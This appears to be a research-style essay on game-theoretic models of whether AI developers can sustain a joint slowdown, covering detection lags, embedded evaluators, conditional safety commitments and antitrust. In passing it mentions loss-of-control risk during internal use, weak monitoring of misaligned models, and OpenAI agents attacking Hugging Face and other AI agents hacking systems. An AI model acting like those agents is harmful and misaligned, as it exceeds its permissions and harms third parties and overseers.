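In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that how long a delay a joint slowdown can survive depends on how dangerous the race is. If the danger is slight, firms race even when they can see each other's progress perfectly. If it is severe, they can keep to a slowdown however late they see that progress. In between, a slowdown lasts only if each firm would find out soon enough that the other had broken it.

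### A race with a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold represents how much progress safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time. Firms that pace move along the threshold together at speed *g* and face no risk.

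This race has no finish line, and firms earn profits throughout. A firm that races makes its own profits grow at a rate α and its rival's shrink at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, and that the hazard is the same however far the leading firm is above the threshold. A stream of profits is worth its current level divided by

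discount rate + hazard − growth rate.

If both firms pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40. If both race, profits grow twice as fast but may end at any time, so racing is worth 1/(2 + hazard). That is 0.43 when the hazard is 0.3 and 0.36 when it is 0.75.

In general, racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profits. A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing gains more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's speed has not changed. These two numbers divide races into three kinds:

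| Hazard | In the example | What the firms can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Race; no lasting slowdown is possible |
| **Between the two** | 0.5 to 1 | Both pace or both race |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α** | Above 1 | Pace; racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle range, each firm would gain by racing if its rival kept pacing regardless. Both keep pacing because of the threat that if either one races, both will race forever after. Above the upper limit, firms pace without this threat, because the extra growth isn't worth the danger even to a firm that races alone.

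Risk may also rise as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. For this case, Fudenberg and Koh calculate the constant hazard that would give racing the same value, and the two limits then apply to that hazard.

### When a leader lets its rival catch up

So far the firms have been level. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, which adds no danger while the follower is still behind. The leader can either stay on the threshold until its rival draws level, after which both pace, or race too and keep its lead for as long as no disaster happens.

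In the example, a leader that waits sees its profits stand still, because its own progress at half speed adds 1 to their growth and the follower's race takes 1 away. With a lead of *G*, the wait lasts 2*G*, and waiting is worth

1/3 + e^(−6*G*)/15.

Comparing this with 1/(2 + hazard) gives the largest lead that a leader would give up:

| Hazard | Largest lead it gives up | Its profits compared with the follower's |
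|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.04 | 14% higher |
| **0.75** | 0.13 | 48% higher |
| **0.9** | 0.29 | 2.4 times as high |
| **Above 1** | Any | Any |

If the leader is far enough ahead, both firms keep racing forever. In the one-shot race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large known lead makes the leader careful, because it can take precautions and still win. In the model here, a lead brings extra profit at every moment, and slowing down means losing it. A pause is therefore hardest to arrange when one firm is well ahead, unless the danger is severe.

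The leader will slow down only if it also expects the follower to pace after catching up. When the hazard is 0.9, a leader that is 0.1 ahead gets 0.37 by waiting if the follower then paces, and 0.345 by racing at once. If the follower will keep racing, the leader gets only 0.340 by waiting, so it refuses to slow down.

A slowdown can also start too late. Suppose two firms are tied and already above the threshold. To get back to safety, they must stop completely and wait for the threshold to reach them. While they wait, their profits don't grow and a disaster can still happen. At a hazard of 0.9, waiting is worthwhile only if they are no more than 0.06 above the threshold, and they would pass that point after racing for 0.12 time units. Beyond that point, firms that use the pacing strategy race forever.

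### What a firm can do unseen

Now suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a deployment lag *L*. A model starts to earn money and create risk when the firm releases it, which is also when the rival learns of it.

A firm that secretly breaks the slowdown moves at speed 1 while its rival moves at *g*, so it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* by the time the rival finds out, after a delay of *L*. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because neither firm can go faster than 1. The rival's faster progress also takes another *L* to reach the market. Until then, the cheating firm's lead among released models keeps growing, and afterwards it is permanent.

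Two payoffs show how tempting this is. If the rival never answered, secret racing would be worth 1/*a*, where

*a* = *r* − α + β*g* + hazard.

If the rival answered at once, it would be worth the same as joint racing, which is 1/*b*, where

*b* = *r* − α + β + hazard.

With a lag of *L*, the firm gets a weighted average of the two:

(1 − e^(−*aL*)) × 1/*a* + e^(−*aL*) × 1/*b*.

The longer the lag, the more weight falls on the unanswered race. The slowdown holds if this average is no higher than the value of pacing, and the longest lag at which it holds is *L**. In the example, where pacing is worth 0.400, the figures are:

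| Hazard | Race answered at once | Race never answered | *L** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| **0.75** | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| **0.9** | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

For instance, at a hazard of 0.75, the average reaches 0.400 when the answered race has a weight of 0.55. Since *a* is 2.25, it has that weight at a lag of 0.27.

Greater danger allows slower detection because it lowers a firm's payoff from racing whether or not rivals respond. At a hazard of 0.6, a breach lowers a firm's payoff by only 0.015 compared with pacing if rivals respond immediately, and raises it by 0.076 if they don't respond, so even a short head start makes cheating worthwhile. At 0.9, the loss is 0.055 and the gain is 0.017, so the head start has to be long. As the hazard approaches 1, *L** grows without limit.

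Faster safety work has a similar effect. If *g* is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.75 rises from 0.27 to 0.83. A firm that races in secret then gains a smaller lead, and pacing firms give up less growth.

These lags are in abstract units of time. To illustrate them in years, suppose that racing would double a firm's profits every year if its rival stood still (α = 0.7), that a racing rival would cut them by 45 per cent a year if the firm stood still (β = 0.6), and that firms discount profits at 20 per cent a year. With *g* still at 0.5, a slowdown is possible once the hazard reaches 5 per cent a year. At 6 per cent, the longest lag it can survive is about two and a half months. This rises to about a year at 10 per cent and about two years at 15 per cent. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI firms, but the example suggests that a lag of a few months matters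 most when firms think the danger barely justifies slowing down.

Quick detection makes a joint slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one. Both firms racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every detection lag, even when the hazard is high. If two firms are level and one is racing, the other would lose profits by slowing down without reducing the danger, because the racing firm determines how far the technology has advanced.

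### If stopping is permanent

Firms in this model can resume racing at any time. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), however, each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops for good. Only developing new technology is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point where the hazard becomes at least as large as the growth in profits that a firm gets from its own progress. From that point on, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too. Each firm knows this, so neither has to fear that its rival will keep going if it stops. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, because the last one left would stop, the last two would foresee this, and so on.

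News that travels slowly weakens this reasoning. The first firm to stop loses profits as its unaware rival advances, and disaster can still strike. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together is still one too. With a constant hazard λ higher than α, the rate at which news arrives (1 divided by the average delay) has to be above

*r*α/(λ − α + β)

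to rule out racing forever.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, *r* is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1. The average delay can then be as long as 15 time units, even though a race would last only 1 on average before disaster. This means a firm will stop first if its rival has more than about a 6 per cent chance of noticing before disaster. Such a small chance is enough because stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, while racing forever is worth about 1.2.

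Faster news creates its own, smaller problem. Each firm wants to stop second, with slightly better technology than its rival, so both may keep going past the point where they should have stopped. But the advantage of stopping second lasts only until the news arrives, so when news is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

The danger also has to end when development does. If a finished system stayed as dangerous as it was during development, stopping would not protect a firm, so firms would care only about how fast the danger was growing. A high but constant danger would then not stop the race. Raising the danger by the same amount at every stage would prolong the race, because firms would have less of a future to protect.

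### When firms doubt their rivals

A firm may also worry that its rival will never stop racing, whatever it sees. *Racing to Ruin* models this by assuming that each firm is either rational or a type that always races. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's.

Rational firms can now stop in two ways. Both can stop on the same date without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Faster news helps a firm that stops first. But it also undermines stopping together, because a firm loses less by racing past the agreed date until it sees that its rival has stopped.

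Better monitoring can therefore do harm before it does good. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational:

| Average delay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Over 2.3** | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| **0.56 to 2.3** | Every firm races forever |
| **Under 0.56** | A rational firm can gain by stopping first |

Distrust this deep may seem unrealistic. If each firm thought its rival had a 50 per cent chance of being rational, and the average delay was 2, the chance that two rational firms would race forever would be at most 4 per cent. But distrust matters more when the race is less dangerous. If the hazard falls from 1 to 0.6 and the average delay stays at 2, the level of trust below which every firm races forever rises from about 9 to about 38 per cent.

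Public statements could raise trust a little. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed that this would be preferable. But a firm that planned to keep racing could say the same thing, so rivals would learn more from seeing a firm pause.

### Why information helps here

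In the one-shot models, more information often makes a race more dangerous, and firms have no chance to respond to a broken promise. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep making decisions over time, so they can also use what they learn about a rival to judge how it has behaved. Each firm restrains itself because the other would see a breach and respond.

This changes which races are most worrying. In the 2013 model, firms that know they are level take no precautions. In the pacing model, level firms are best placed to slow down together, because neither has a lead to give up. The models disagree because a firm in the 2013 model can gain a winning advantage from a tiny cut in safety before its rival can react, while in the pacing model the rival reacts so quickly that there is almost nothing to gain.

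Monitoring can sustain a joint slowdown, but it can also trigger a race by revealing a large lead. Suppose two firms agree to be monitored and the first report shows that one is 0.2 ahead. At a hazard of 0.75, the leader is unwilling to give up a lead that large, so it races. The same monitoring would have kept the firms pacing if it had begun when they were level. Monitoring therefore works best if it starts before a large gap opens.

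Firms can also use good information to keep an unsafe agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range of hazards, if *r* plus the hazard is less than α, two firms can both earn more by taking turns to race ahead than by pacing. Each waits while the other races because it expects its own turn. The example in years meets this condition at a hazard of 10 per cent. Such firms would be cooperating but running a risk of disaster that pacing avoids.

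### Evaluators as a way to shorten the lag

A long delay in seeing rivals' progress can make a slowdown impossible, so firms may benefit from binding themselves to reveal their internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a firm could disclose its progress, and they name METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

This has begun to happen. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company started giving a METR team employee-like access in October. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic keeps some safety-related information private, partly because details of computing power and training, for example, are commercially sensitive. Rivals will therefore learn how risky METR thinks Anthropic's models are, but perhaps not how fast Anthropic is advancing, which is what a rival in the pacing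 model needs to know. An evaluator could certify only that a company had kept to the agreed pace, which would reassure rivals without revealing trade secrets.

The evaluator would also have to report quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR published it on 19 May, nine weeks after that period ended. In the example in years, a slowdown at a hazard of 6 per cent can last with a lag of up to about eleven weeks, so a nine-week delay would leave a margin of only about two weeks. If a firm began to race just after one assessment, the evaluator would also not detect it until the next one.

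Testing models just before release barely shortens the lag. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Apollo, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, is concerned with dangers during internal use, but a firm could also hide months of progress from evaluators who see only the final version.

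Both firms' progress has to be visible, because a firm's temptation to cheat depends on how long its own breach would go unnoticed. If Anthropic's progress were visible within days and OpenAI's only after a year, whether the slowdown could last would depend on OpenAI's lag. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, but argues that these fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

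Reports to governments would also help, but rivals wouldn't see the private ones, so the regulator would have to punish a breach of the slowdown itself or announce it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) sets out what developers should reveal about the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of models they use internally. Developers could put some of this in public documents and some in private reports under laws such as California's SB 53.

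### When the lag isn't fixed

The pacing model gives both firms the same fixed lag, but real firms can choose how long to keep a model to themselves. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also mentioned forces that would shorten the lag, including leaks, commercial pressure and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

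The law doesn't solve this problem either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that an unclear line between "research" and "deployment" could let companies use powerful systems internally without triggering any legal duties.

A firm in the model has some reason not to hide its progress for too long, since it earns nothing from an AI system until release. But a real developer can use a hidden system to speed up its own research. The model also caps speed at 1. If a firm could secretly move at speed 2, a lag of *L* would hide a lead of 1.5*L* in the example instead of 0.5*L*.

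Even if the detection lag stays fixed, it can become too long. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start, but growing computing power cuts this to 8.6 months a year later. An inspection system that takes ten months to notice a breach is therefore fast enough at first but too slow after a year. The problem is worse between similar rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

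Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating, however. In Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough, because a country that is caught ends up in a race it would rather avoid. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of not being caught in time.

### Secret risks and empty threats

In the pacing model, hidden progress creates no danger until release, so a firm can build its lead without risk. But real internal work may be dangerous straight away. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use, long before release.

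The result depends heavily on when the hazard arrives. Suppose that moving faster than the agreed pace brings the full hazard at once, while profits still arrive only after the lag. The firm then risks losing the profits it would have earned in the meantime. In the example, if the hazard is above 0.5, racing in secret is worth less than keeping to the agreed pace, however long the lag. Firms that believed internal work was this dangerous would have much less reason to cheat, although they would do more harm if they did.

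In Gan's model, greater danger does not always make a slowdown easier to keep. A threat to resume the race works only if a country would carry it out. When Gan assumes that a race would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume the race after a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and after about six months the threat becomes believable. Rising monitoring costs then end the agreement after about ten months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do not need such a threat once the hazard is high enough, because neither wants to race.

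### Disputed thresholds and other competitors

Both firms in the pacing model know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it will rise, but real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. A firm that thinks the threshold is higher than its rival does may believe it is keeping the agreement when its rival sees a violation. The rival would then race forever because of a misunderstanding. A written limit on something measurable, such as the computing power used for training, would reduce that risk, even if it tracked safety less closely.

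Firms also have some control over how fast safety work proceeds. Gan finds that an agreement lasts longer if it requires both sides to do the same safety research, with checks that they do it. In the main example, this extends cooperation from about 19 months to 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both.

The pacing model has only two firms. With more, each firm's progress would have to be visible to the others, and the firm that could hide its progress the longest would be the hardest to hold to the agreement. A newcomer that races only until it catches up and then paces with the rest need not end the slowdown, but one that never slows down would. If it started 0.3 behind in the example, it would catch the pacing firms after 0.6 time units. After that, their restraint would no longer reduce the danger, and each would do better by racing. If they foresaw this,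 the slowdown would probably collapse earlier, because the only punishment for cheating shortly before the newcomer caught up would be a race that was about to start anyway.

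## Do AI developers' own commitments depend on what rivals can do?

AI developers' safety policies also reflect the worry that a reckless competitor could make everyone else's restraint pointless. For example, some promises apply only if rivals are far behind or take comparable precautions.

The main conditions are in four documents. OpenAI's Charter (2018) sets out the company's principles, and its *Preparedness Framework* contains its rules for models with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's equivalent of that framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The fourth document is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

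| Promise | Information that triggers it | Who judges | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Charter** | A careful rival is close to building AGI | OpenAI | Up: OpenAI stops racing |
| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Down: OpenAI may relax its requirements |
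| **Anthropic, when ahead** | No rival will soon have a comparable model | Anthropic | Up: Anthropic delays until it can argue that the risk is contained |
| **Anthropic, when rivals are careful** | All close rivals can argue that the risk is contained | Anthropic | Up: Anthropic matches them, delaying if necessary |
| **Google DeepMind's framework** | Others in the field don't adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind | Down: the company may not adopt them either |

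Google DeepMind's condition is the least specific. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its decision to follow the protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them, because some precautions do much less good if only one developer takes them. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

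### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this promise could suit a laggard. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the laggard is 0.2 behind. If the laggard keeps racing, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the laggard's expected payoff is 0.20. If it stops for good, the leader can take every precaution, and the laggard's payoff rises to 0.50. But a laggard that only pretended to stop could then win with a safety level just below 0.8, which is worth more to it than 0.50. The leader will therefore take every precaution only if it trusts the promise.

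A leading firm can't rely much on this wording, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help and whether it was ahead. If two firms were nearly level, each could believe that it would finish first.

It is also unclear how seriously OpenAI still takes the promise. Not For Private Gain, a campaign about the company's restructuring, lists the promise and the rest of the Charter as surviving the restructuring. But according to Index.vn, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside for a rival. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

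### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025, OpenAI added a the provision to its Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

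Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. A rival's carelessness is an odd reason to add a second dangerous system. The best argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one system do little good if people who want to misuse AI can use another. That argument is weaker for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system is a separate danger.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the undercutting that makes the 2013 race so dangerous. If every developer followed such a rule, none could use it to become the least careful. But standards could still fall to just above those of the least careful firm.

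Only a rival's release triggers the condition, so a powerful model that a rival keeps to itself doesn't count. This makes the condition easier to check than most others about rivals. The condition still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

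### Anthropic's condition of being ahead

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had no condition about rivals. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and if it believes it lacks a significant lead, it no longer promises to delay potentially dangerous development, according to The Edge Singapore.

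Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced systems. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The main promises about rivals apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic will consider this level reached when AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A July revision narrowed the second test so that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

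Once Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, it must consider whether any rival will soon have one too. If it has "clear evidence" that none will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's promise is easiest to keep when the company is far ahead, because it can use some of its lead for safety work and still finish first. A leader in that position has the most reason to abandon a Windfall Clause.

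How much the promise adds depends on how a leader would behave without it. It would add little in the 2013 model, where a leader known to be far ahead is careful anyway, but more in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where such a leader may keep racing.

Secrecy could prevent Anthropic's promise to slow down from ever taking effect, because the promise depends on clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead. That evidence will be hard to get, since a rival may have a strong model that it hasn't released. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies, and says it will then use its best judgement. A rival that was far behind could strengthen the commitment by giving Anthropic proof of how far behind it was.

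If rivals are close, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their level of protection, delaying if necessary, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can show they have contained the risk. This resembles the conditional commitment in the two-firm example, which gave the other firm a reason to be careful. With several rivals, though, the promise no longer applies if even one of them can't make a convincing case that it has contained the risk.

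Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs no more to introduce. It doesn't promise to delay a model while it does this work.

No promise to delay covers a close race in which some rival is careless or its precautions are unknown, though the race models with public information suggest that close races are the most dangerous. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. But rivals can't count on a pause that Anthropic hasn't promised.

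Anthropic judges all these conditions itself. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approves decisions about models and interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, but they have no power under the policy to order a delay.

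Anthropic has a further reason to avoid losing its lead. In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei argues that a company can raise the industry's safety standards more effectively when it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right about that influence, some delays would reduce Anthropic's ability to improve its rivals' behaviour. A firm that wanted to race for other reasons could make the same argument.

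### Pledges to share the prize

No AI developer appears to have adopted a Windfall Clause in the six years since O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it. OpenAI's abandoned profit cap came closest. After deciding to drop the cap, OpenAI said its controlling nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

The stake is worth something to the nonprofit long before any windfall arrives, and its value grows with the company. Like the old cap, it does little to restrain rivals, which can still keep their whole windfall if they win the race.

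### The 2026 calls to slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a global mechanism to pause AI development. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company attached two conditions, that the other leading labs take part and that there be a credible way to show they had slowed.

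The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Quartz, 2026), which did not suggest that it was preparing to stop. But a firm can sincerely prefer a joint pause and still race without one, as the firms do in the first two-firm example.

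In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure, and that society might need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Their endorsement did not require them to slow down, because the signers asked only for the means to do so later.

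Of the steps in Amodei's September essay, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the one on outside evaluators. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require coordination between companies in democratic countries. Agreements with authoritarian governments would depend on whether each side could verify what the other was doing. Amodei argues that coordination would let developers gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

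Some rivals were already moving in this direction. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. But Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace, partly because Anthropic was winning the race.

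A laggard might have the same worry. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader that slows down first lets its rival catch up. Amodei's plan doesn't have the leader slow down first, so a joint slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead. Rivals that were only slightly behind might ask for something in return for slowing down, such as access to the leader's discoveries.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. Lotz reports that Amodei wrote that the company's six-week training delay was "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve the next one would take up about 15 per cent of that lead, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would take up most or all of it. That is a good reason to want the longer wait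 only if rivals have to observe it too.

The 14-day wait also applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, so Anthropic can still use the new model for safety work during that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude separate today's systems from a dangerous level of capability. The waits would then add up to at most 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. Amodei said the wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

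### What developers can learn about each other

A condition about rivals works only if the developer can tell whether rivals meet it. To learn about anything newer than rivals' released models, the developer relies mainly on leaks and on what rivals choose or are required to disclose.

Anthropic's risk reports cover its models' capabilities and the precautions it takes. Under the July policy, a report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic expects each report to remain applicable for several months. The public version leaves out some sensitive details. Outside reviewers see more, but they may not disclose confidential information such as a model's design, cost and size. As with METR's assessments, rivals learn more about Anthropic's precautions than about its speed.

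Public reports can also mislead readers about safety. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models had limited abilities. After seeing examples that were missing from the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that had read only the public report might have overestimated Anthropic's safeguards.

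Some promises depend on rivals' safety. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires "strong evidence" that its close competitors have contained the risk. Reviews by outsiders with access to private material could supply that evidence. METR's earlier review of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI applied a similar process to several firms at once. But an outsider's approval of a firm's safety doesn't show whether that firm is ahead.

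Disclosure laws also focus on safety. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, 2026).

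An incident can accidentally reveal what an AI agent is capable of, such as breaking into a well-defended system. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called that summer's hacking by AI agents a "warning shot". Rival developers could also treat the news as evidence of how capable the agents were. But none of the laws these legislators sponsored requires developers to tell one another how fast they are progressing.

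### What antitrust law allows

Developers could agree to exchange this information, but antitrust law makes that risky. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to develop products more slowly would be an obvious candidate for a legal challenge, because customers would wait longer for better products. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic proposed in June.

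Safety isn't an automatic defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers could argue that their case is different because they would be limiting a specific danger instead of competition in general, but they couldn't be sure of winning.

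Exchanging information can also be illegal if it weakens competition. Courts are most suspicious when firms privately share current details about their own plans, and less so when the data are old or combined. Until 2023, for example, US agencies had a policy that protected some exchanges between health-care providers. To qualify, a third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and it had to be impossible to identify an individual provider's figures.

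A joint slowdown needs almost the opposite, because firms have to learn quickly which of them has broken the agreement. In the earlier example, with time measured in years and a hazard of 6 per cent, data more than three months old would arrive too late. An industry average wouldn't identify the firm that had cheated.

An evaluator that certified only whether firms had kept to the agreed pace could reduce the legal risk, but a court could still object to the agreement to slow down. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would be legally safer, because the firms would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

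Six days after Amodei's September essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

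To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement. Companies can legally act alike if each has its own reasons. But a public offer to slow down if others do the same can look like an invitation to agree, and so could a written policy that depends on rivals' conduct. Even a weak case may lead lawyers to advise against the conversations that a joint slowdown requires. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

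### Has news about a rival changed a promise?

News about rivals has changed release dates. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Two years earlier, The New York Times had reported that Google, alarmed by the success of ChatGPT, planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google's plan comes closer to a change in safety policy, but both companies were reacting to products that were already public.

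Changes to commitments are harder to trace to a particular discovery about a rival:

| Change | Reason the company gave | News of a rival's capability? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI decides to drop its profit cap, May 2025** | Many strong competitors, and a need for capital | Partly |
| **Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause, February 2026** | Pausing alone might leave the world less safe | No specific news |
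| **Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, September 2026** | Faster AI progress, and an attack by OpenAI's agents | Partly, but mainly news of danger |
| **Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026** | Security and alignment work | No |

The February change looks most like a response to rivals' progress. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. But Anthropic's policy describes the danger of pausing alone as something that hadn't happened yet, and the company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness. Anthropic may have known something about a rival's unreleased model or feared losing customers and investors, but neither is established.

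Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, and GovAI raises the concern that other developers will use this change to justify weakening their own promises. They could do so without learning anything new about Anthropic's capability.

The September commitment is the clearest case of a developer giving news about a rival as a reason to promise more. In his essay, Amodei cited both AI's growing role in AI development and an attack by a group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a more capable group with similar aims could cause catastrophic damage within a year.

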